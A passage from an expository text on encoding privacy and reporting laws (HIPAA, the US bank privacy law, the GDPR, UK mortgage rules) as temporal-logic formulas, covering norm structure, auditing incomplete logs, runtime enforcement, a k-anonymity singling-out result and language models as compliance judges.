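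Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, expressed parts of this theory in temporal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). A permitting norm allows a transmission *if* a condition holds, such as a hospital disclosing health information for treatment. A denying norm allows a transmission *only if* a condition holds, as when HIPAA requires the patient's authorization for disclosing psychotherapy notes. Barth and colleagues tried this on five HIPAA clauses and four bank clauses, and DeYoung and colleagues extended it to all the clauses on transmission.

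A transmission is lawful if it satisfies at least one permitting norm and every denying norm. With ∨ for "or", φ⁺ for permitting norms and φ⁻ for denying norms, the core of the translation is:

□ ∀p ∀r ∀m [ Send(p, r, m) → MaySend(p, r, m) ]

MaySend(p, r, m) = (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

The formula defines which transmissions between two parties are lawful and requires every actual transmission to be one of them. It contains no operator for obligation. A transmission is unlawful if it fails to satisfy even one denying norm, however many norms permit it. For example, a hospital that sends psychotherapy notes to another clinic for treatment without the patient's authorization satisfies the permitting norm on treatment but still breaks the law, unless an exception applies.

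HIPAA forbids any disclosure it does not permit, while the bank law allows disclosure unless a clause forbids it. HIPAA's 84 clauses consist of 58 permitting norms, 7 denying norms and 19 exceptions. The bank law's 15 clauses consist of 5 denying norms and 10 exceptions. With no permitting norms, the formula would have made every disclosure unlawful, so the encoders had to add one that is always true.

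The encoding of an exception also depends on the type of norm. An exception to a denying norm gives the sender another way to comply, so it is joined to the norm with "or". For example, a therapist who wrote psychotherapy notes may use them for treatment without an authorization. An exception to a permitting norm adds a condition, so it is joined with "and". For example, HIPAA permits a hospital to report domestic violence only if it informs the victim.

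This structure makes it fairly easy to compare the formulas with the law clause by clause. Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program* has the same advantage because it translates HIPAA one statement at a time into Prolog, a logic programming language, and publishes the two versions side by side. But some legal definitions affect the whole translation. The bank law defines a "consumer" as either the individual or the individual's legal representative, so throughout the bank formulas DeYoung and colleagues had to replace the basic term for sending a message.

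### Two clauses with time limits

The bank law's opt-out clause forbids a bank to disclose a consumer's nonpublic information to a company outside its corporate group unless the consumer has had the opportunity, before the first disclosure, to say no. The formula uses another temporal operator, SINCE. The expression φ SINCE ψ means that ψ held at some earlier moment and φ has held from then until now. In simplified form, for bank b, outside company r and consumer q:

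Discloses(b, r, q) → [ ¬OptsOut(q, b, r) SINCE≥c Notice(b, q, r) ]

The bank may disclose the information only if it sent the consumer a notice at least c days earlier and the consumer has not opted out since. The encoders needed c because a notice sent one minute before the disclosure gives the consumer no time to reply, but the clause doesn't specify a number of days. A bank that sends a notice on 1 June and discloses the information on 20 June complies if c is 14 days but breaks the law if c is 30.

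The formula also determines how long an opt-out lasts. If the consumer opts out on 5 July, the bank may not disclose the data. But if the bank sends a new notice on 1 August and the consumer ignores it, the formula allows disclosure again once c days have passed, because the consumer has not opted out since the latest notice. The clause does not specify whether a bank can override an opt-out by sending another notice. An encoder who thinks it can't would instead write ◆≥c Notice ∧ ■ ¬OptsOut, which requires a notice at least c days old and no opt-out at any time before the disclosure.

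Another clause requires a bank to give customers a "clear and conspicuous" account of its privacy practices when the relationship begins and at least annually while it lasts. From the start of the relationship, the formula requires:

◇≤365 [ Notice(b, q) ∨ Ends(q, b) ] W Ends(q, b)

The formula p W q means that p must hold until q happens, or forever if q never happens. Therefore, at every moment of the relationship, either a notice or the end of the relationship must come within 365 days.

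This formula allows a bank to send the first notice 11 months after a customer opens an account, although the law requires one at the outset. The companion report, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), gives a fuller version that adds the missing condition. That version still treats "annually" as "within 365 days", so a bank that sends its notices every 1 January would break the formula after a leap year, when the notices are 366 days apart.

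Some duties have a time limit that nobody can express as a number. A hospital has to offer patients the chance to keep their details out of its directory. If a patient arrives in a coma, the hospital may list them before making the offer, but must make it "when it becomes practicable to do so". DeYoung and colleagues again use W: it must remain impracticable to make the offer until the hospital makes it. The logic can express the order of events, but a person has to say when the offer became practicable.

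### What stayed outside the logic

DeYoung and colleagues left out whole sections of the laws because those sections don't regulate particular transmissions. One section of the bank law tells government agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for the security and confidentiality of customer records. No single message satisfies or breaks that duty, so a formula about messages can't test it. They also left out a HIPAA provision under which a hospital is not in compliance if it "knew of a pattern of activity" by which a recipient of its data materially breached their agreement. A hospital could therefore satisfy every formula while storing its patients' records on an insecure server.

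Many terms in the translated clauses are uninterpreted predicates. Every clause but one depends on what a message contains, which a program can't simply look up when the message is free text. Nearly all the HIPAA clauses and half of the bank clauses also depend on someone's purpose or belief. For example, a hospital may give the police information about a dead patient to alert them to the death if it suspects that a crime caused it. Without the suspicion condition, the clause would allow this disclosure for any patient who dies. The condition can hold even if the patient died naturally, because it depends on what the hospital suspected.

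The law also doesn't make clear whether the purpose of a disclosure limits how the recipient can later use the information. HIPAA lets a hospital disclose information to a public health authority for controlling a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues found nothing in HIPAA that settles whether the authority can then use it for anything else. Barring other uses would protect patients better, but it can get in the way of care. Under this reading, if a doctor sends blood to a laboratory and forgets to list billing as a purpose, the laboratory can't charge for the test and may not complete it.

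*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes automating part of this judgement by treating purpose as a planning problem. The auditor starts with a model that scores how well actions serve a purpose such as treatment. A program then checks whether the logged actions could belong to a best plan for that purpose. If they couldn't, and the rule allows the information to be used only for treatment, the auditor may conclude that someone broke the rule. Someone still has to build the model and decide how much each action contributes to treatment.

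DeYoung and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the audit work. A bank's lawyers can approve one standard annual notice, which a program then only has to recognize. A hospital can also design its information desk so that staff see only directory information and answer only directory requests, which guarantees the purpose of whatever they disclose. They estimate that, with such measures, 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 8 of the 15 bank clauses would need no audit effort per transmission. Including clauses that need only small checks by trained non-experts raises the totals to 47 and 12. The remaining 37 HIPAA clauses and 3 bank clauses need doctors or lawyers. These are the encoders' own estimates, and they count clauses rather than disclosures, so they don't show what share of a hospital's daily disclosures a program could check.

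### A loophole after two transfers

The translation also exposed a gap in the bank law. An outside company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have disclosed it to the second company directly. The rule is meant to prevent banks' partners from making disclosures that the banks could not lawfully make themselves.

Suppose a bank sends a customer's data to an insurer, the insurer sends it to a marketing firm, and the marketing firm wants to sell it to a data broker. The four companies are not affiliated with one another, and the insurer does not count as a financial institution under the law. Because the insurer received the data from a bank, the clause applies to it, and it may send the data to the marketing firm only if the bank could have done so. But the marketing firm received the data from the insurer, so the formula's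 condition "received the data from a financial institution" is false for the firm, and the clause is satisfied whatever the firm does next. It can sell the data to the broker even if the customer has told the bank not to let the broker have it.

DeYoung and colleagues consider this a loophole in the wording and propose that the clause apply to any company whose information *originated* at a bank. They define this recursively:

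Origin(b, x) holds if bank b sent the information to x, or if some y sent it to x and Origin(b, y) holds.

The insurer qualifies because the bank sent it the data, and the marketing firm qualifies because the insurer passed the data on. So the restriction follows the data through any number of transfers. Ordinary temporal operators can't express this, because each one adds only one step to the chain. DeYoung and colleagues therefore used a logic with fixed points, which allow a formula to refer to itself.

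DeYoung and colleagues already needed fixed points because the original clause is circular. It makes one disclosure lawful only if another would be, so MaySend appears in its own definition. Circular definitions can have several solutions. If disclosure A is lawful only when B is, and B only when A is, we can consistently call both lawful or both unlawful. They chose the solution that makes the most transmissions lawful, because they held that a formalization should not forbid anything the law does not.

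The clause also doesn't say which date determines whether the bank could lawfully have made the disclosure itself. If the customer opts out in April and the insurer passes on the data in May, the bank could not lawfully have made the same disclosure in May, but perhaps it could have in March. DeYoung and colleagues chose the date of the actual transmission because the clause doesn't mention time.

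The repair would probably serve the law's aim better than the wording does, but it changes the law. A court might read "receives from a financial institution" to include indirect receipt, which would make the repaired formula faithful. If it did not, a company that built the repair into its compliance software would block sales that Congress left lawful.

### Auditing a log with gaps

An auditor using these formulas needs a method that works when much of the information is missing. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) marks every basic statement as true, false or unknown. The blank cell in the chatbot example would be unknown, whereas many programs would treat it as a "no". A statement may be unknown because it needs human judgement, concerns the future, or depends on data in another database, or because the log failed to record something.

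Their algorithm, reduce, takes a formula and a log, works out everything that can be determined from the log, and returns a shorter formula with only the unresolved parts. The auditor runs it again on the shorter formula when more information arrives. Garg and colleagues proved that each run finishes, that the shorter formula gives the same verdict as the original on any later version of the log, and that it contains no statement whose truth can already be determined from the log.

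One of their examples is a rule modelled on HIPAA. If someone asks for their own information, an administrator in the records department must reply as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. The log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7, and an entry for day 11 is added later.

| Latest entry | What the log shows | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | Alice's request on day 3, and no reply | Whether a proper reply comes by day 33, with no earlier chance to send one |
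| Day 11 | Bob, of the records department, has sent Alice a message | Whether the message contains her record, and whether a reply was infeasible on days 3 and 7 |

If Bob's message turns out not to contain the record, he can still comply by sending it in time, provided no earlier reply was feasible. If day 33 passes without any reply and the log is complete, the formula reduces to "false" and the program reports a violation. If the log is incomplete, the program can't report a violation, because the reply may exist elsewhere.

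The formula checks feasibility only at log entries, so "the earliest feasible time" becomes "the earliest feasible entry in the log". The auditor has to judge feasibility on days 3 and 7, when the log has entries, but not on day 5, although Bob might have been free to reply then. In a busy hospital, where the log may have an entry every few seconds, the auditor would have to make the same judgment thousands of times.

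The HIPAA translation contains 881 basic statements, and 578 of them need human judgement. Garg and colleagues estimate that modest changes, such as standard message formats, would let a program settle 402 of the 578, leaving 176 that still need human judgement. A program could then settle every statement in 17 clauses, at least 80% of the statements in another 24, and at least half in another 29. It could settle none in six clauses, but five of those contain only one statement each.

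These savings depend on labels. In one example from Garg and colleagues, the sender labels each message with its subject, the kind of information and the purpose, and the program reads those labels. They acknowledge that a label on the contents may be inaccurate. If someone labels a message "appointment reminder" and attaches a full medical history, the program checks the message as if it contained only a reminder.

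The published version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that the algorithm ran fast enough for practical use on simulated HIPAA logs, but simulated logs can't show how often real hospitals' records are incomplete or how much time auditors would save.

A hospital will rarely have enough auditors to answer every remaining question. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, therefore add a second algorithm that recommends what to inspect and how often, based on earlier audits, the audit budget and the losses that violations cause. They also suggest running reduce before a disclosure, on a log that includes the proposed message. The program would then approve the message, reject it or list the conditions the sender has to check. DeYoung and colleagues prefer to let messages with unchecked conditions through and audit them later, because blocking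 them would be dangerous when a doctor needs a file in an emergency.

### Asking a language model instead

More recently, researchers have begun giving the remaining questions to language models. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), a model decides whether individual statements are true and a conventional program checks them against a temporal formula. The models were very good at judging single statements but had trouble with questions about the order and timing of events. The researchers wrote seven temporal patterns in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached, but none of the three reliably improved the models' accuracy. In Alice's case, it would be sensible to have a program count the 30 days and ask the model only whether Bob's message contains her record.

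Even a fairly accurate model would make many mistakes in a large audit. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge whether other models had leaked private health information, and GPT-4o detected leaks with 93% accuracy. Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 disclosures, 100 of them unlawful, and a model is right 93% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 93 of the unlawful disclosures and miss 7, but it would also flag 693 lawful ones, so about seven in eight flags would be false alarms. Newer models may do better, but judging the purpose of a disclosure is harder than spotting a leaked name or date.

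Consistency matters as well as accuracy. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that models' judgements about privacy norms change with small variations. A program from the speeding experiment might have used a strange definition of a single offence, but it applied that definition to every driver. A model might treat two patients differently even when their cases are alike in every relevant way.

Measuring such errors requires known correct answers, and *Privacy Conductor* describes two sets of test cases that take these answers from the law. GoldCoin generates cases from HIPAA's provisions, while PrivaCI-Bench uses real court decisions and takes the ruling as the correct answer. Neither source can supply the answer to every question in an audit. For example, a court can decide after hearing witnesses whether a hospital suspected a crime, but a model that reads only the patient's file can at most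 judge whether there was reason to suspect one.

A model could also apply the law correctly and still miss what contextual integrity is meant to protect. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reducing the theory to compliance with regulations, which do not always match the norms people live by. The marketing firm's sale to the data broker is an example. A model should approve it under the wording of the bank law, even though the customer gave the information to a bank and may never have heard of either company.

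## The GDPR as a specification to monitor and enforce

The US formulas covered only messages passed from one party to another. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more, because its duties apply whenever an organisation processes personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using it. The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and a processor is a company that processes it on the controller's behalf. The Regulation has 99 articles and has applied since May 2018. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

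Two groups have translated the GDPR with different aims. A team in Luxembourg and Bologna set out to encode nearly everything it requires of companies. David Basin, François Hublet, Srđan Krstić and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, encoded parts that a program can check against a log or enforce while a system runs.

### Nearly the whole law in 966 formulas

The team in Luxembourg and Bologna built DAPRECO, the collection whose consent formula had the timing error described earlier. *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic* (Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, 2020) reports 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules, which define what counts as what. For example, one rule makes processing count as lawful if the data subject has consented to it. The total overstates how much law the formulas contain, since each obligation or permission needs a companion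 constitutive rule for technical reasons. The team skipped Articles 51 to 76, on supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Board, because they wanted to check companies rather than regulators.

The formulas use reified input/output logic. An input/output rule is a pair (a, b), which returns b when a is given. DAPRECO sorts its pairs into three sets:

- If (a, b) is in C, then a counts as b.
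- If (a, b) is in O, then b is obligatory given a.
- If (a, b) is in P, then b is permitted given a.

A program first applies C to the facts of a case, then applies O and P to the facts and everything they count as. A breach occurs when O returns something that contradicts the facts. "Reified" means that events are treated as named things, so that one statement can refer to another. If the shop's act of informing Alice is event e, a second statement can be "the shop attaches an icon to e". Each rule can then be a flat list of conditions instead of nested formulas.

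Article 12(7) shows how this works. It lets controllers combine the information they owe data subjects with standardised icons, and adds that icons presented electronically "shall be machine-readable". Simplified, with y for the controller, w for the data subject and i for the icon, the two rules are:

( Informs(e, y, w), Attaches(y, i, e) ) ∈ P

( Informs(e, y, w) ∧ Attaches(y, i, e) ∧ Electronic(i), MachineReadable(i) ) ∈ O

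Suppose a shop emails Alice a privacy notice with an icon that is just a picture. The second rule returns the obligation MachineReadable(i), but the icon isn't machine-readable, so the shop is in breach. If the shop sends no icon, only the permission applies, and there is no obligation to breach.

Even this short provision lost some of its meaning when it was formalized. Under the Article, the icons are meant to give a meaningful overview of the processing in an easily visible and intelligible way. The permission rule omits this purpose, so it covers confusing icons as well as helpful ones. The full versions of both rules also apply only if the controller has nominated a processor. On a literal reading, they exclude a shop that handles its customers' data itself, unless another rule counts the shop as its own processor.

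Robaldo and colleagues handle exceptions with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program can't prove it. Under Article 8, a child's own consent to an online service makes processing lawful only from age 16, or from a lower age set by national law, which can't be below 13. In DAPRECO, consent makes processing lawful unless the program can derive that the data subject is too young. If a website never asks its users' ages, the program can't derive this for anyone, so it treats every child's consent as valid. As with the blank cell in the chatbot log, the encoder has decided what happens when a fact is missing, but here the default favours the company.

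DAPRECO can at least record disagreements about what the law means. Lawyers may dispute, for example, whether every unauthorized access to data counts as a data breach. Robaldo and colleagues invented three court rulings, under which the answer is yes, no, and yes except during a security test, and stored them as mutually exclusive alternatives. Someone still has to choose one before the program can return a verdict, but a reader can see the choice and change it.

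Vaguer terms remain just as vague when formalized. Article 12 requires information in "a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", and DAPRECO represents this with a single predicate, "clearness". Article 17(2) requires a controller that has published data it must now erase to take "reasonable steps" to inform others who are processing copies. The simplified formula that Robaldo and colleagues print changes this duty by requiring that the controller inform them and that the communication be reasonable. A controller that makes a serious effort but fails to reach one of the others therefore violates the formula even though it has complied with the law.

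A lawyer might notice this, but only after learning to read the formulas. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, in *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text*, report that even computer experts needed repeated explanations. They therefore wrote two versions that were easier to read and showed them to legal experts, who unanimously found one of them understandable. They tested whether lawyers could follow the translation but not whether it was right, and left a full legal validation for later. Lawyers have reviewed only a small part of DAPRECO, and they missed the timing error in that part.

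### "Every use was preceded by consent"

The Zurich group writes its formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, the language used earlier for Article 50 of the AI Act. One of the examples in Hublet and colleagues requires that consent has preceded every use of personal data. With a for the application, d for the data, u for the user and p for the purpose, it reads:

□ ∀a ∀d ∀u ∀p [ Uses(a, d, u, p) → ◆ Consent(u, a, p) ]

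The formula ignores withdrawal, although Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time. The SINCE operator from the bank formulas can add it:

□ ∀a ∀d ∀u ∀p [ Uses(a, d, u, p) → (¬Revokes(u, a, p) SINCE Consent(u, a, p)) ]

The following invented log gives different results under the two formulas.

| Day | Event | With ONCE (◆) | With SINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice consents to a shop's use of her data for delivery | | |
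| 2 | The shop uses her address for delivery | Complies | Complies |
| 3 | The shop uses her address for advertising | Breach | Breach |
| 4 | Alice withdraws her consent for delivery | | |
| 5 | The shop uses her address for delivery | Complies | Breach |

Neither column settles whether the processing on day 5 is lawful, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing in Article 6(1). If Alice has ordered a lamp and still wants it, the shop may need her address to perform the contract, and then it doesn't need her consent.

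*Monitoring the GDPR* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois, 2019) therefore allows a use if the organisation has claimed another legal ground, or if the data subject has consented and not withdrawn. It acknowledges that a monitor can verify only that a claim exists, not that it would hold up in court. Claims also never expire in its formula, so a contract that ended years ago still justifies a use today. Its consent event names the person and the class of data but not the purpose, so Alice's consent to delivery would also cover the advertising on day 3.

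Their treatment of erasure shows how easily an encoder can adopt two readings of the same rule without noticing. Article 17(1) requires erasure "without undue delay", which they encode as within 30 days. They also want to prohibit any use of erased data. Their formula in the text forbids any use after the person has *requested* deletion, but the version in their summary of all the formulas forbids any use after the controller has *performed* it. If Alice asks on day 1 and the shop deletes her data on day 25, an email to her on day 10 violates the formula in the text but satisfies the one in the summary.

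### Seventeen violations in a grant-maker's files

Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on a real log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants to promote the legal and architectural professions. The log contained 12,151 events from 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. None of the events mentioned consent or legal grounds, so the researchers first had to translate them into those terms. "Application received" became consent, because applicants had to tick a consent box. "Approve" became a legal ground for using the applicant's account number, a review became a use of the application, and "Complete" became the deletion of both the application and the account number.

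MonPoly, a monitoring program, then checked the translated log almost instantly and found 17 violations:

- In seven cases, the foundation had an account number before it had approved the application, so it had no legal ground for holding the number yet.
- In one case, it paid out money with no approval on record.
- In eight cases, an applicant withdrew the application and the foundation never deleted it.
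- In one case, someone recorded a payment after the file was complete, which counted as using deleted data.

The foundation broke no GDPR duty, since the log is older than the Regulation. Under the GDPR, the eight undeleted applications would point to a real problem, the lack of a deletion procedure, while the late payment entry looks like sloppy bookkeeping. Arfelt and colleagues say there were no false positives by the letter of the law, because trivial mistakes are violations too.

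That depends on the translation of the log, which MonPoly does not check. Applicants could not submit the form without ticking the box, and the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a regulator might not accept the tick as consent. Because "Complete" counts as deletion, the monitor would report no violation even if a finished file were still on the foundation's server.

Arfelt and colleagues wrote formulas for provisions in eight articles, so much of the Regulation is not monitored. They left out organisational duties, such as appointing a data protection officer, and duties about the content of messages. A monitor can check that a company sent a reply, but a human auditor has to read a sample to see whether the replies are any good. This is a sensible division of labour for a company that receives thousands of requests.

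For two principles, Arfelt and colleagues wrote formulas that no monitor can use. Storage limitation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and the formula requires them to EVENTUALLY delete whatever they collect. As with the chatbot's duty to answer questions about its nature, a monitor can't find a breach without a deadline. Data minimisation limits collection to what is necessary, and the formula requires organisations to eventually use whatever they collect. Arfelt and colleagues point out that an airline may ask for an emergency contact and, if all goes well, never use it. The airline needs the contact in case of an unlikely emergency, but the formula would treat it as unnecessary if it were never used.

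### What a system can be made to do

Monitoring finds violations after they occur. In runtime enforcement, an enforcer tracks a system's actions and sends it commands to prevent violations. Hublet and colleagues call an event observable if the system reports it, suppressable if the enforcer can stop it, and causable if the enforcer can make it happen. For example, using data is suppressable if the system always requests permission from the enforcer first, and erasing data is causable if the enforcer has access to a delete function.

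A specification is enforceable if some enforcer can guarantee that the system always satisfies it. The consent formula is enforceable because the enforcer can block any use of Alice's data that she hasn't consented to, even though it can't cause her to consent. The 30-day deadline for erasure is enforceable too, provided that the enforcer can delete the data before time runs out, without waiting for a new event.

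A duty can be clear and still be impossible for software to enforce. Article 33 gives a controller 72 hours after becoming aware of a data breach to notify the authority. An enforcer can send an email on time, but the deadline depends on when someone became aware of the breach, and no system records that. Or suppose a contract requires any partner holding a copy of Alice's data to delete it within 30 days of her request. The shop's enforcer has no control over the partner's servers, so it can guarantee compliance only by never sharing the data.

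Hublet and colleagues rule out such solutions with a stricter concept. A specification is *transparently* enforceable if the enforcer intervenes only when the system would otherwise violate it. Blocking a use that has no prior consent is transparent, but refusing to share anything isn't, because most partners might have deleted their copies on time.

In *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), Hublet, Basin and Krstić applied the method to web applications, with a specification centred on data subjects' rights. They built three applications as case studies and report that enforcement added only modest work for developers and a modest delay at runtime. These applications were built to work with an enforcer, whereas a hospital or bank with thirty-year-old software would first have to change every program that touches personal data so that it requests permission.

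### Four requirements, one automatic check

The 2024 study by Hublet and colleagues sets out four requirements for an enforceable legal specification:

- **Enforceability:** some enforcer can guarantee compliance, given what it can observe, suppress and cause.
- **Instrumentability:** the real system reports those events and obeys those commands.
- **Faithfulness:** the formula expresses an acceptable reading of the law, and documentation says exactly what each event means.
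- **Understandability:** lawyers and programmers can both read the formula after moderate training.

A tool called WhyEnf checks enforceability, and people have to check the rest.

To test their method, Hublet and colleagues converted all 966 DAPRECO formulas into temporal logic and reworked those for seven articles. Besides the timing error and the undocumented terms, they found variables that did nothing. In the formula for Article 7(1), the consent event didn't specify which controller had received the consent, and processing was "based on" a purpose rather than on consent, as in the GDPR. WhyEnf confirmed that the corrected formula is transparently enforceable. The enforcer blocks processing whenever the system can't demonstrate consent.

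No lawyers took part, so these corrections need the same legal review as the original formulas. Some of the errors may also have come from the conversion, because parts of DAPRECO's logic had no exact semantics and Hublet and colleagues had to reconstruct them from descriptions. The corrected formula also relies on the system to report that it can demonstrate consent, and the enforcer does not check whether a regulator would accept the evidence.

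### Earlier warnings

A company can also look for violations before it builds a system. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) expresses a legal duty and a system's requirements in temporal logic. A solver then searches for a sequence of events that satisfies every requirement but violates the legal duty.

One example uses a Canadian health-data rule against accessing outdated information. The planned system may read a record only if it first collected the record at least 15 days ago, and may read a value only if it collected or updated that value within the past week. It must also wait a week between updates. The solver found that the system could still break the rule, because these requirements do not stop it from collecting the same item again. Suppose it collects a patient's address on day 0, collects it again as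 address A on day 12 and as address B on day 13, and then reads A on day 16. The system has met every requirement but used an old address. Banning it from collecting an item twice fixed the problem. Feng and colleagues tested 24 properties in five case studies. When the search finds nothing, it rules out only violations with up to a chosen number of events.

More recent work provides earlier warnings in running systems. In *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties*, Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) present a monitor that reports a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. In their example, an AI agent must always choose the cheapest concert ticket and must also end up with a particular ticket that costs €100. Once a €95 ticket appears, the agent can no longer satisfy both conditions, and the monitor reports this at once. They have a prototype but did not test it on data protection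 law, where it could be useful. If a company receives a deletion request with a 30-day limit and then locks the data for 60 days, an ordinary monitor reports the violation only on day 30 or 31, when it is too late to unlock the data.

Researchers have also begun encoding newer EU laws. *DAOnt* (Leyva-Sánchez, Linde et al., 2025) models the main concepts of the Data Act, which has given people access to the data from their connected products since September 2025. It makes three provisions of the 50-article Act checkable. In one of its six sample contracts, a man asks for the data from his smartwatch and the manufacturer provides nothing. That is an easy case, and a manufacturer that answers after five weeks would be a better test because the Act requires access "without undue delay".

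Language models can now draft such rules too, but *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) concludes that reliable results require structured checks and targeted human review.

### A definition that contradicted the regulators

All these projects keep the law's terms as predicates and leave someone else to decide what they mean. In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020), Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim instead gave one term, "singling out", a mathematical definition.

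The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their data are anonymous. Recital 26 names "singling out" as one way someone might identify a person, but the Regulation doesn't define it. In 2014, under the previous law, the EU's data protection authorities advised that a technique called k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out. A table is k-anonymous if every row looks the same as at least k − 1 others, usually because someone has replaced exact values with ranges, such as an age of 34 with "30–39".

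Cohen and Nissim start with a dataset of n rows, each drawn independently from some population. A description, such as "born on 15 March", isolates a person if exactly one row matches it. This alone doesn't prove that anything has leaked. If w is the probability that a random member of the population matches the description, someone who has never seen the data isolates a row with probability:

n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1)

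Cohen and Nissim define predicate singling out as using released data to produce a rare description that matches exactly one row of the dataset. The description must be so rare that a blind guess would almost never isolate a row, because more common descriptions can do so by chance. For example, in a dataset of 365 people, a guessed birthday isolates someone about 37% of the time. A method of releasing data fails if an attacker who sees the release can single out a row in this way with more than negligible probability.

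They proved that k-anonymity can fail this test. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and many columns, and k is 5. The attacker picks a group of five identical rows. Because there are so many columns, the group's shared description may fit only one person in a billion. The attacker then adds an arbitrary condition that each original record has a one-in-five chance of meeting, for example by scrambling all its exact values into a number and asking whether that number ends in 0 or 1. The chance that exactly one of the five meets it is:

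5 × 1/5 × (4/5)⁴ ≈ 41%

The combined description fits one person in five billion, so a blind guess would isolate a row about twice in a million attempts. The attacker succeeds 41% of the time, and for larger groups the success rate stays above 36%. The proof requires assumptions about the data and how the table was generalised, which Cohen and Nissim argue are mild. They also proved that differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to published results, prevents predicate singling out.

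The result depends on whether the definition is faithful to the GDPR. A company could object that the attacker ends up with a strange description and no name, and that Recital 26 covers only means "reasonably likely to be used". Cohen and Nissim would answer that the recital lists singling out as one of those means and doesn't require a name. Under their reading, preventing predicate singling out is necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, because there are other ways to identify people. A regulator who rejects their definition has to supply another, since the 2014 advice did not define singling out precisely.

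### "Legitimate interests", "necessary" and "appropriate"

It is hard to see how to do the same for some of the GDPR's most important terms. Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, unless the data subject's interests or rights override them. An encoder can easily write this down:

LegitimateInterest(i) ∧ Necessary(use, i) ∧ ¬Overridden(i, u) → Lawful(use)

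All three conditions are uninterpreted predicates. Suppose a shop analyses Alice's purchases to detect stolen cards and also to advertise. Under Recital 47, fraud prevention is a legitimate interest and direct marketing may be one, so this condition is the easiest to assess. To decide whether the analysis is necessary, someone has to ask whether the shop could catch as many thieves with less data. The log is little help here because it records only what the shop did. Weighing the shop's interest against Alice's is harder still. It may matter that she is 15, or that the purchases reveal a pregnancy.

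Under Article 32, "appropriate" security measures depend on the state of the art, the cost and the risk. An encoder can borrow from technical standards to make this more specific. Robaldo and colleagues link the GDPR's rule that processors must report data breaches "without undue delay" to an ISO standard for cloud services that says "promptly", and add a rule that prompt reports are not delayed. Such links can give companies something definite to do, but this one replaces one vague term with another, and a standard written for ordinary cloud storage may be too weak for a database of psychiatric records. The links also go out of date, since encryption that was appropriate in 2018 may not be now.

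Nazarenko and colleagues, in *Legal Knowledge and Information Systems*, doubted that programs would evaluate GDPR compliance on a significant scale in the near term, partly because legal interpretation is hard to formalize. For Article 6(1)(f), that still seems right. A company can still automate the procedure around the judgement. It can require a written assessment of the shop's interest and Alice's, signed by a named lawyer, and have an enforcer block the analysis until the signature is in the log. The enforcer will then allow the analysis regardless of how long the lawyer spent on the assessment.

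## Financial reporting rules and derivatives contracts as code

A company that has to weigh "legitimate interests" makes that judgement only for its own systems. Banks also interpret reporting rules separately. These rules require them to send regulators regular figures on their loans, trades and capital, and each bank pays its own lawyers and programmers to turn the same instructions into code. UK regulators have explored whether this could be done once for everyone, and the derivatives industry now does so for some of its own reports. It has also tried to turn contracts into code.

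### A mortgage rule in JavaScript

In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises more than 50,000 UK firms, and the Bank of England ran a six-month pilot with six banks. They called the idea Digital Regulatory Reporting. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report*, which gives the participants' views rather than the regulators', describes the two rules they automated. One requires a bank's core capital to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Under the other, no more than 15% of the mortgages a lender sells may exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income:

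(mortgages with credit > 4.5 × declared income) ÷ (all mortgages) ≤ 0.15

Engineers and specialists in the rules wrote the conditions in JavaScript, a general-purpose programming language. The regulator's computer sent the code to each bank's computer, which ran it on invented data in a standard format and returned only the result. To change a rule, the regulator would send new code.

An encoder has to interpret the mortgage condition even though it contains no vague word like "obvious". Suppose a lender sells 1,000 mortgages and 148 of them, or 14.8%, exceed the limit. Five of the other customers each earn £40,000 and borrow £179,500, just under their limit of £180,000, and the lender adds a £999 fee to each loan. If "credit" includes the fee, 153 mortgages, or 15.3%, exceed the limit and the lender is in breach. The definition may be in another document, since the instructions for one report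 are often spread over many. The pilot team found that even instructions meant to be unambiguous often lack the detail that code needs, so a person has to make assumptions.

The team sorted faulty definitions into four kinds. A definition may cover something its author meant to exclude, leave out something its author wanted covered, or rely on undefined terms. It may also be clear but require information that the firm doesn't have. The team accepted that no definition can be completely unambiguous, because each uses terms that need defining themselves. It aimed for terms that both regulators and firms understand.

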